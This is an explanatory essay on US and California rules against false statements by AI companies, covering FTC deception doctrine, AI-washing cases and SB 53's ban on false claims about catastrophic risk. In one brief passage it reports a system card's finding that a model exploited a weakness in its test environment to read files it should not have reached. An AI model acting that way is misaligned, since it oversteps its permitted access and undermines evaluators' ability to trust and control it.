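# Truthfulness rules for AI companies, from advertising to executives' statements about safety

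## What AI companies say about safety, and where they say it

US law prohibits companies, including AI companies, from making false claims about their products in advertisements. Since January 2026, a California statute has also prohibited developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. But much of what the public hears about AI safety comes from executives and employees speaking on podcasts, posting on X or testifying before legislative committees. Should a false claim that would be unlawful in an advertisement also be unlawful when a chief executive makes it in an interview?

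On September 12, 2026, within about nine hours, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development and said they would put safety ahead of growth, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote that the company would slow down without waiting for Congress, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman*. The companies weren't directly selling anything in these statements, but many people had reason to care whether they were true. Meanwhile, state attorneys general have sued OpenAI. Florida and Texas both want Altman held personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) and Smalley's *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026). In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other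 Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers and the public about its safeguards.

### Developers, frameworks, system cards and commitments

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) defines a frontier developer as a company that trains an AI model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting the original training run together with any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded company with little revenue can therefore be a frontier developer without being a large one. Some duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers. The full text of the law is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of AGORA, an online collection of AI laws.

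"Catastrophic risk" has a narrower meaning in the statute than in conversation. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
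- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, by a model acting without meaningful human oversight;
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that encourages one teenager to self-harm does grave damage and still falls outside this definition.

A safety framework, which SB 53 calls a "frontier AI framework", is a document in which a developer publishes how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve that existed by December 2025. Nine of the twelve companies set capability thresholds, such as the ability to give a novice real help towards a biological weapon, at which a model would need stronger safeguards.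 Eight set conditions under which they would stop developing a model. Companies also revise their frameworks, sometimes quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of the framework from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, between February and May 2026, and a fifth after those. A claim that a company followed its framework therefore has to refer to a particular version.

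A system card is a report that a developer publishes when it releases a model, describing the model's capabilities, testing and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, and parts of it are unflattering. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that an outside tester saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic described its *Claude 4.1 System Card*, a supplement from 2025, as "provided for transparency and informational purposes". SB 53 has since required developers to publish risk information with each new frontier model, which they may do in a system card.

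A safety commitment is a public promise by a company or its executive to do something for safety, such as testing a model, funding research or pausing. Many appear in companies' safety frameworks, but some are made separately. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" ("compute" means computing power). *AI companies' commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several good reasons for developers to make such promises publicly: an announcement draws attention to a good practice, makes the company more likely to carry it out, earns the company credit and may lead competitors to do the same. But the company gets the credit when it makes the announcement, which may be years before the work is finished.

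### Channels and audiences

AI companies and their employees talk about safety through at least seven channels, each meant mainly for a particular audience.

| Channel | Who speaks | Who relies on it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | The company | Customers deciding whether to buy or subscribe |
| System card | The company | Business customers, outside researchers and regulators judging a particular model |
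| Press release or company blog post | The company | Journalists and, through them, the public; people considering a job there |
| Interview | An executive | The general public, including customers and investors |
| Personal post | An executive or employee | Followers, journalists, people at other AI companies |
| Testimony or letter to legislators | An executive | Legislators deciding whether to pass a law, and how strict to make it |
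| Investor filing | The company | Investors deciding whether to buy, hold or sell its securities |

Statements about safety rarely stay with their original audience. For example, OpenAI made its 2023 promise in a company blog post that ended by inviting researchers to apply for jobs, so prospective employees were among its first readers. In May 2024, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team, it had never received anything close to that share. Two months later, five US senators cited both the blog post and Kahn's article in a letter to Altman, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), and asked whether OpenAI planned to honour the promise. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied in writing that it would, over multiple years, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to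 safety in letter to US lawmakers*. The Capitol Forum's opinion article *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* treats the promise as a representation to investors, because OpenAI was raising money when it made it.

OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. When the senators asked about the promise, they described it as 20 percent of "its computing resources", without a date. These are very different amounts for a company whose stock of chips is growing fast, and someone who heard about the promise only secondhand could not have told which one OpenAI meant.

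There is fairly direct evidence that legislators rely on what executives say outside advertisements. In August 2024 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman about a "discrepancy between your public comments and reports of OpenAI's actions", according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024). They wanted information to judge whether federal intervention might be necessary. Executives also address legislators about that decision. In June 2026 Altman urged Congress to fund testing by the Commerce Department and to reject a rule that would require models to be approved before release, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (2026). A legislator who trusts companies to hold back a dangerous model voluntarily will probably see less need for such a rule.

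The evidence is thinner for ordinary customers. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that people across the political landscape seem to agree that developers' public statements have helped to shape what consumers expect of AI systems. This is one commentator's reading of a debate about whether chatbots give accurate answers, and no survey supports it. Still, if interviews shape expectations about accuracy, they probably shape expectations about safety too.

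The spread of statements across many channels also makes contradictions easier to find. The law firm Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) points out that the new state AI statutes require companies to produce a detailed compliance record, written for various audiences and on various timetables. That record adds to what companies already say in securities filings, earnings calls, investor presentations, websites and marketing. Cooley warns companies that they may face claims under more than one law if the accounts diverge. Outsiders can also use the record to check a confident remark in an interview against a document that the company had to publish.

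### Six statements

The following statements are invented test cases for the rules. They all concern one imaginary large frontier developer that has published a safety framework.

- **A.** An advertisement for the company's model: "Tested by independent experts."
- **B.** The model's system card: "The safeguards required by our safety framework were in place at release."
- **C.** The chief executive, in an interview: "We will give a fifth of our computing power to safety research."
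- **D.** The same chief executive, in a post on social media: "Safety is our first priority."
- **E.** An employee, in a post from a personal account: "Nobody here knows how to control the next model."
- **F.** An executive, in testimony to legislators: "If a model crossed a danger threshold, we would pause."

Statements A, B and C have real counterparts. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house and also engaged outside evaluators, which a copywriter could shorten to statement A. SB 53, now in effect, requires large frontier developers in California to comply with their own frameworks, so their system cards might well contain a sentence like statement B. Statement C follows OpenAI's promise in the senators' looser wording.

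Statements similar to Statement D appear across the industry. In May 2024, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted on X that "we need to keep elevating our safety work", Kahn reported. They were answering Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever and had just resigned. Leike had posted that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By September 2026, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

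In July 2026, workers at leading AI companies also publicly called for a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. Statement E is blunter, but companies have come close to saying the same thing. OpenAI wrote in its Superalignment announcement that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI".

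In Statement F, an executive makes a commitment that several frameworks already contain. Meta, for example, wrote in its framework that it would stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if it could not mitigate the risk, according to METR's comparison. An executive who repeats such a clause to a committee drops the qualifications around it, leaving open how the company would decide that a model had reached the threshold and how long a pause would last.

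### The laws that may apply

Four bodies of law bear on these statements.

Federal and state deceptive practices laws forbid statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal law. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* explains that the FTC can act on broken promises to consumers even when a company made them in a blog post or public forum.

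Frontier AI statutes require frontier developers in particular to make disclosures and be truthful, and California was the first state to enact one, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Securities law forbids false or misleading statements to investors if they are material, meaning likely to affect an investor's decision. It allows puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* applies this distinction to claims about AI.

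Constitutional free speech law limits how far legislators can take any of these rules. It protects commercial speech, meaning speech tied to selling something, less than other speech, and it does not protect commercial speech that misleads.

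## When an advertisement for an AI product is deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the main federal law on advertising, prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Act does not define "deceptive", so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) drew a test from its past decisions and court rulings. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (FTC, 1983), a representation or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The FTC applies the same test to AI products.

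### The FTC's test

The FTC first works out what an advertisement conveys. If the claim is express, the FTC can tell from the words alone. An implied claim is not stated, but consumers infer it from the advertisement as a whole. For example, the Listerine mouthwash label once placed "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a mention of colds and sore throats, and the FTC held that this implied that Listerine prevents colds. When an implied meaning is less obvious, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that reasonable consumers understand the advertisement that way. Companies have no general duty to tell customers everything useful, so an omission is deceptive only if it makes something else misleading.

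Next, the FTC asks whether the claim is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The FTC doesn't need to show that most people would be misled, because a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough. A misunderstanding by only a few people is not enough, so a baker can use the name "Danish pastry" even though a few people may believe that it all comes from Denmark. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a company aims its advertising at a particular group, such as doctors or children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

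The FTC generally leaves puffery alone, but it rejected a puffery defence from a company that advertised a television antenna as an "electronic miracle", because the phrase lent weight to the company's other exaggerated claims. The FTC also generally allows opinions, unless the speaker doesn't honestly hold them or consumers would reasonably take them to imply facts. It generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, which matters for AI because few customers can check a developer's judgement of its own model.

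Finally, the claim must be material, meaning likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct regarding the product. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. In a 1972 case about Firestone's tyres, it noted that it had required "scrupulous accuracy" in safety claims. The FTC is slower to bring cases about cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, because a seller who wants repeat customers has little reason to lie about them. Customers can't easily judge the safety of an AI model, so this reason for restraint doesn't apply.

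None of these steps depends on what the advertiser intended, so a company that sincerely believes a false claim can still break the law. The FTC also doesn't have to find a particular customer whom the claim fooled, as Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, noted in comments to the agency. Evidence of intent still helps the FTC, because if a company meant to convey an implied claim, the FTC presumes that consumers could reasonably read the ad that way and infers that the claim was material.

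A disclaimer may not correct a false impression. Many people read only the headline, so accurate small print beneath it may not help them. If a deceptive claim first brings a customer to the seller, the seller may have broken the law even if the customer learns the truth before paying. Listerine's advertisements stated that the product could not absolutely prevent colds, but they also promised fewer colds, and the FTC found that they still conveyed the false message. By the same reasoning, an accurate 200-page system card wouldn't necessarily correct the impression left by a misleading advertisement for the model.

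### Evidence before the claim

Before making a factual claim, an advertiser must have evidence for it, which lawyers call substantiation. The FTC reasons that an objective claim implies that the advertiser has grounds for it. An advertiser without grounds has therefore misled consumers, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

How much evidence a company needs depends on the claim, as the FTC's separate *Statement on Advertising Substantiation* explains. If an advertisement mentions a particular kind of support, as in "tests prove", the company must have at least that support. Otherwise the FTC weighs factors such as the type of product, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of obtaining evidence and the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable. The FTC can therefore challenge a claim that an AI model is safe by showing that the company had no adequate basis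 for it. It doesn't have to prove that the model is unsafe, which might be very difficult.

### Enforcement by states, customers and competitors

Only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act, and it can't easily get money for a first offence. To get money from a company that refuses to settle, the agency must win an order in its own administrative proceeding and then bring a second case in federal court, as DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) explains.

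Every state has its own deceptive practices law, which the state's attorney general can enforce, and most also let customers sue. California has several such laws. Its False Advertising Law covers statements that a company knew, or with reasonable care should have known, to be untrue or misleading. A company can violate its Unfair Competition Law without even being careless. Each law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total can be very large if an advertisement reaches many people. A customer who sues under these two laws must have lost money or property and must prove that the claim was false or misleading, but state officials can demand that the company produce its evidence for the claim.

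Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, a federal statute on trademarks and false advertising. They must show that a rival made a false or misleading statement in commercial advertising or promotion, that the statement was material, and that it harmed or is likely to harm their sales or reputation. Showing that the rival lacked evidence for the statement usually isn't enough. But if the advertisement cites tests, a competitor can win by showing that those tests don't establish the advertised conclusion. Other AI developers have the expertise to show this, but those that make similar claims may not want to invite the same scrutiny.

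### The AI cases

In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of cases against companies that it accused of using AI to deceive people. The best known is against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had not tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the chatbot's work. The final order prohibits DoNotPay from claiming, without evidence, that its product performs like a human lawyer. The order also binds officers and employees who have notice of it, when they act in connection with advertising or selling the product.

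Three of the other cases concerned companies that promised customers an income from online shops. The FTC settled them in 2025 with orders that bar the sellers from falsely claiming that AI will make a product more profitable or effective, according to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026). The fifth was against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate customer reviews. The FTC accused Rytr of giving other people the means to deceive, but in December 2025 it set aside its order and criticised that charge as too broad.

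The FTC continued to bring cases against "AI washing", which means exaggerating or inventing a product's AI capabilities. Atleson (2025) reviews several of these cases in *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's 'AI Washing' Cases*. He is a former FTC attorney who led one of them.

| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Remedy | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Its chatbot could substitute for a human lawyer | No testing against that standard | $193,000; notice to subscribers | FTC |
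| FBA Machine | Customers could make money from AI-powered online shops | A deceptive business opportunity scheme | $15.7 million settlement | Atleson |
| Workado | Its detector identified AI-written text with over 98% accuracy | About 53% accuracy on non-academic text | Limits on future claims; notice to customers | Atleson |
| Growth Cave | Its software would automate nearly all the work of running an online course | Users had to upload advertisements, set appointments and write messages themselves | Ban on misrepresenting what AI will do for a product | DLA Piper |
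| Cox Media Group and two marketing firms | Their tool listened to conversations through smart devices, with consent, to target advertisements | No such tool existed; the firms resold email lists | $930,000 in total; ban on similar misrepresentations | DLA Piper |

The companies in the table settled, so no court decided whether the FTC's allegations were true. The FTC (2026) made the Cox Media orders final on August 27, 2026. DLA Piper counted that case as the agency's thirteenth on AI washing since 2024. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone, which is hard to reconcile with DLA Piper's total.

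Both agree that many recent cases concern marketing to other businesses. According to DLA Piper, seven of the last eight did. An AI developer that sells mainly to companies therefore can't assume that the FTC will leave it alone. A firm can also be charged for writing misleading sales material for someone else to use. The two smaller firms in the Cox Media case faced an additional charge for this, and the FTC still considers it a proper use of the theory it narrowed in Rytr's case.

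The advertising industry also has its own reviewer, the National Advertising Division, whose recommendations aren't legally binding. Fleischaker lists three problems that recur in its AI reviews: features advertised before release, demonstrations that suggest better performance than the product can consistently deliver, and productivity claims that rest on users' impressions. The division's reviews of Apple, Google and Microsoft each illustrate one of these problems, in that order. Apple advertised its Apple Intelligence features as "available now" when some, including an improved Siri, had not been released. Google promoted its Gemini model with a video in which it had shortened the model's answers and response times. Microsoft cited surveys in which users said that its Copilot assistant made them more productive, but the division found that the surveys showed only a perception of productivity.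 The division recommended that Apple and Microsoft change or drop the claims.

### Claims about safety

Nearly all of these cases concern what a product can do. A few others come closer to safety:

- **Evolv** sold AI-powered security scanners to schools and other venues, and the FTC accused it of exaggerating how well they detected weapons. The settlement allowed some schools to cancel their contracts.
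- **NGL Labs** ran an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers and claimed to have "world class AI content moderation". The FTC alleged that this was false, among other charges, and the settlement barred the company from offering the app to anyone under 18.
- **IntelliVision** claimed that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. The FTC alleged that it lacked the evidence.
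- **Pieces Technologies** told hospitals that its software very rarely invented facts about patients. The Texas attorney general considered the stated error rates probably inaccurate and reached a settlement with the company in 2024.

In these cases the product was supposed to protect someone or avoid a particular kind of error, and a regulator could measure how often it did. A claim about a general-purpose model's safeguards is harder to check because it covers many possible uses. The California Attorney General's case against OpenAI concerns claims of this kind and may show how a court would handle them.

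Materiality could also be harder to prove for the most severe risks. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child cares whether it encourages self-harm. It is less clear that a customer would reject a chatbot because it might help a stranger make a biological weapon. But the FTC doesn't ask whether consumers' preferences are justified. If a survey showed that many customers would avoid such a chatbot, a false claim about this risk would probably be material. The FTC might not need the survey, because it presumes that safety claims are material, although the examples in its 1983 statement concern the safety of the product's own users.

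### The FTC's proposal on accuracy

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed to apply the test to how AI systems answer questions. The FTC (2026) said that President Trump had ordered it to do so. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, points out that earlier AI cases mostly concerned claims about capabilities, whereas this proposal concerns the objectives that a company designs its system to pursue.

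Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the theory of deception. AI companies have represented, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim to give users what they ask for or would expect, as accurately as the technology allows. Consumers therefore expect answers free of undisclosed ideological aims. A company misleads them if it secretly trains its model to distort factual answers in order to correct what the company sees as historical injustices. The company could avoid liability by disclosing the model's aims, but one line buried in the terms of service might not be enough.

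The FTC distinguishes deceptive advertising from hallucinations, which are false statements that a model produces because of the technology's limits. Hallucinations would not in themselves be deceptive, but a company could deceive customers by understating how often they occur. The same distinction would make sense for safety. A company doesn't deceive anyone merely because users sometimes get around its safeguards, but it does if it claims this never happens.

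Under the proposal, compliance with a state law would not excuse undisclosed steering. The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI law, which it thinks may push companies into altering answers to avoid liability for discrimination. The agency suggests that federal law may override state laws that require such deception.

Critics object that there is no neutral model to depart from. Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), explain that a newly trained language model reproduces patterns in text and isn't yet very useful. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, partly by collecting people's judgements about which answers are better. A single factual answer can be right or wrong, but the groups argue that the accuracy of a model as a whole has no clear meaning. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting*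 (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, also argues that the FTC has misunderstood how companies build AI systems.

This objection is strong against a general duty to be accurate but weaker against the FTC's example of a company that deliberately distorts a factual answer and hides that it did so, because identifying that distortion doesn't require defining a neutral model.

Other critics say the FTC has the facts about bias backwards. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the idea that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. Beaudet, writing for the industry group The Digital Chamber, gives the example of facial recognition, which may need further training to work equally well on black and white faces. The FTC's own case against IntelliVision supports these critics, since the agency treated freedom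 from bias as a quality that a buyer might reasonably want.

Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, complains that the FTC's proposal does not identify one false advertisement or deceived consumer. The FTC doesn't need to show that anyone was deceived, but it does need to show that a company made a representation. For this, the proposal quotes AI companies' own marketing, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). But general praise of a chatbot as helpful or reliable probably doesn't convey a specific claim about how the company trained it, and in an actual case the FTC would probably need a survey to prove that it does. If the FTC succeeded, the same reasoning could extend to safety, since companies' marketing as a whole might then imply claims about their safeguards that no single advertisement makes.

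The advocacy groups also object on free speech grounds that the government would be judging which views a model may express. A court's ruling may depend on whether it thinks an enforcement action is about the model's answers or the company's marketing.

The proposal has limited practical effect for now. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give. The public comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on July 31. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as proposed at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have finalised it since.

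### Statement A: "Tested by independent experts"

Statement A is a conventional advertising claim, so the 1983 test applies without any new theory. Suppose the company hired two outside biologists, who spent a week checking whether an early version of its model could help someone make a weapon. They found one serious weakness. The company retrained the model and released it without asking them to test it again.

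The express claim is true, since independent experts did test a version of the model. But a reasonable customer could also understand the advertisement to mean that the experts tested the version now on sale, examined its main risks, and were satisfied. All of these implied claims are false or unsupported in this example. If a significant minority of reasonable customers would understand the advertisement to make any of them, it is likely to mislead. The FTC might need a survey to establish this, because the advertisement contains only four words. Materiality would be easier to show, because the company chose to advertise the testing, presumably expecting customers to care about it, and many would take the words as a claim about safety.

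Before running the advertisement, the company would need to hold records of:

- who the experts were, what qualified them, and what payments or other ties they had to the company;
- which version they tested, and how the released model differed from it;
- what they tested for, with how much time and access;
- what they found, including any result that the company would prefer not to publish.

Paying the experts wouldn't necessarily make them dependent, since most outside testers charge for their work. The word "independent" would be much harder to defend if the experts had a financial stake in the company or if the company had the right to suppress their findings.

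The company may also need evidence that the model is safe, depending on what the advertisement conveys. Records of the testing are enough if customers understand only that testing took place, but if they understand that the model passed, the company needs results that support this for the version on sale. Publishing the biologists' findings in the system card might not help, because most customers would see only the advertisement. The company could avoid the problem by claiming less: "Outside biologists tested an earlier version for weapons risks and found a weakness, which we have tried to fix." This wording would be less appealing, which suggests that much of the original's appeal came from claims it only implied.

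## Laws against false statements about catastrophic risk

Advertising law protects buyers. SB 53, California's statute on frontier AI developers, prohibits some false statements about catastrophic risk even when the company isn't selling anything. The prohibition is a few lines long, and most of the statute is about what developers must publish. No court appears to have interpreted the prohibition yet.

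### Who and what the clause covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage it. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their safety frameworks. Neither prohibition applies to statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

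The clause binds frontier developers, and a company becomes one when it starts a large enough training run, not when it releases a model. But the statute defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the computing threshold, so it is somewhat unclear whether the clause covers statements a company makes partway through its first such run. An executive isn't a developer under these definitions, so the clause covers an executive's remark only if the law treats the remark as the company's own.

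The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly and excludes several risks that might otherwise qualify. It excludes the risk from information that people could find in much the same form somewhere other than an AI model. It also excludes the risk from lawful activity of the federal government, so a company that misdescribed the dangers of a lawful military use of its model would probably not break this law. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

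A statement only has to be "about" catastrophic risk. A company that says its model poses no such risk is plainly making such a statement. Whether "Our model is safe" counts depends on the context. Listeners would take it as a claim about catastrophic risk in an interview about biological weapons, but not in one about children's use of chatbots.

"Management of catastrophic risk" is broader. The statute lists ten subjects that a safety framework must address, which suggest what managing the risk involves. They include setting capability thresholds, applying safeguards, using outside evaluators, protecting the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) from theft, responding to incidents, and controlling models that the company uses internally. A company that falsely claimed to test its models in a sealed environment could therefore break the law if the models were capable of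 a catastrophic cyberattack.

SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk doesn't name a medium or an audience, so a false statement can appear in a system card, a speech, a letter to a senator or a podcast. The Lanham Act, by contrast, covers false claims only in commercial advertising or promotion. SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The public never sees these summaries, but the ban still applies to them.

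A developer that keeps quiet doesn't violate the clause, because it has made no statement. But it may violate another part of the statute if it was required to publish or report the information.

### When a statement is "materially" false or misleading

SB 53 doesn't define "materially". In advertising law, a claim is material if it would affect a customer's choice, and in securities law, if it would affect an investor's, but SB 53 isn't written with one audience in mind. The legislature found that the government and the public need timely and accurate information from frontier developers, and it instructed courts to construe the act liberally. A court might therefore ask whether the truth would have mattered to an official or a member of the public trying to judge how dangerous a model is. Under that test, a wrong release date in a system card probably wouldn't be material, but a company's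 report that its model gave novices no help with a weapon, when it had helped a third of them, surely would be.

A true statement can also be misleading. Suppose a developer that has run no tests announces that it has "found no evidence" that its model can help build a biological weapon. The statement is true, but most readers would assume that the company had tested the model for this.

When developers publish the documents that the law requires, they may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A properly described redaction shouldn't mislead anyone, because readers know that something is missing. If the remaining text gives a false impression, the preserved original would show the Attorney General what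 the company left out.

### The good-faith exception

A developer can use the exception only if it acted both reasonably and in good faith. A company that sincerely believed its safeguards worked but never checked them did not act reasonably. A company that had respectable evidence for a claim but privately thought it was false did not act in good faith.

This makes SB 53 more forgiving than the FTC's deception test, under which a sincere advertiser with careful procedures can still be liable. The difference is larger for evidence. The FTC can act against a claim merely because the company lacked substantiation for it, but under SB 53 the Attorney General would first have to show that the statement was false or misleading. The developer's evidence, or lack of it, would matter mainly when the company tried to prove that it had been reasonable. The Attorney General could try to close this gap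 by borrowing the FTC's argument that a factual claim implies some basis, but California courts would have to accept that argument for this statute.

The legislature did not specify who must prove good faith. California courts generally put the burden on the party that relies on an exception, which would be the developer here. That matters because the developer holds the relevant evidence, such as test results and internal messages.

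"Under the circumstances" lets a court consider how the company came to make the statement. An executive answering an unexpected question on live television has less time to check a fact than a team that spends weeks preparing a system card. A court would probably also judge a claim by what the company knew, or could easily have found out, at the time. If researchers discover a new weakness in March, a careful statement from January doesn't become unreasonable, but the company will find it harder to justify repeating that statement in April.

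The exception applies only to false statements. Large frontier developers have a separate duty to comply with their own frameworks, and good faith doesn't excuse a breach of that duty. A company that wrongly but reasonably says it followed its framework might therefore escape liability for the statement and still pay a penalty for the breach.

### Penalties and who can seek them

A large frontier developer that makes a prohibited statement faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same cap applies if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or comply with its framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

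SB 53 forbids frontier developers of any size to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty section covers only large frontier developers. A company that trained a frontier model and had revenue of $400 million last year could violate the clause without owing a penalty under SB 53.

Other laws may fill the gap. SB 53's duties add to those in existing law and don't limit existing remedies. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices, so plaintiffs can base a claim on a company's breach of another statute. The Attorney General might use it against a smaller developer. A customer who lost money because of a false statement might also sue under it, but a court would have to decide whether legislators meant to rule out such suits when they let only the Attorney General seek SB 53's penalty.

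Legislators did not define what counts as a single violation. A company that puts the same false sentence in a system card, a blog post and two interviews may have committed one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or four, with a maximum of $4 million. People disagree about whether sums like these deter companies of this size.

### Employees who report false statements

Outsiders will rarely know that a statement about internal testing is false, but employees may. SB 53 added employee protections to California's Labor Code. These protections apply to a "covered employee", meaning someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone.

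A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a violation of SB 53 to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. It also may not use a contract or policy to prevent such reports. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation. Because a materially false statement is itself a violation, an employee who reports one doesn't have to show that it put anyone in danger.

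If the employer retaliates, the employee can sue and recover legal fees. The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the employer's action, which is the ordinary civil standard. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can also order the employer to stop retaliating while the case is pending.

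Large frontier developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made each report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. So if an engineer used the channel to report that the chief executive had misdescribed a model's safeguards in an interview, the company wouldn't have to send the chief executive the report.

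These protections don't cover everyone who might notice a false statement. A press officer who drafts a false answer for an executive probably isn't a covered employee, although the state's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report legal violations to the authorities. The new section also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or on social media, where many people at AI companies have raised their concerns.

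### How the bill changed before it passed

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and much more demanding bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. Two hearing analyses by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, both titled *SB 53* (2025) and dated July 16 and September 11, show how the bill changed over the summer.

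| Provision | Bill as amended on July 8, 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | Prohibited if about catastrophic risk or its management | Also prohibited if about a large developer's compliance with its framework |
| Good-faith exception | None | Covers statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances |
| Maximum civil penalty | Not yet specified | $1 million per violation |
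| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| What developers publish about outside testing | Results, the testers' access, their independence and any limits on what they could disclose | A summary of how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Summarised confidentially for the state |
| Contractors who report problems | Protected | Not protected |

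After July, legislators increased the bill's penalty to a maximum of $10 million, then cut the maximum to $1 million. They also dropped a requirement for annual independent audits from 2030, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed in July. The committee attributed the narrowing to opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic supported it.

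Under July's version of the prohibition, a developer would have been liable for a materially false statement however careful it had been, much like an advertiser under the FTC's test. The later good-faith exception protects careful developers, but it also lets careless ones argue that they acted in good faith.

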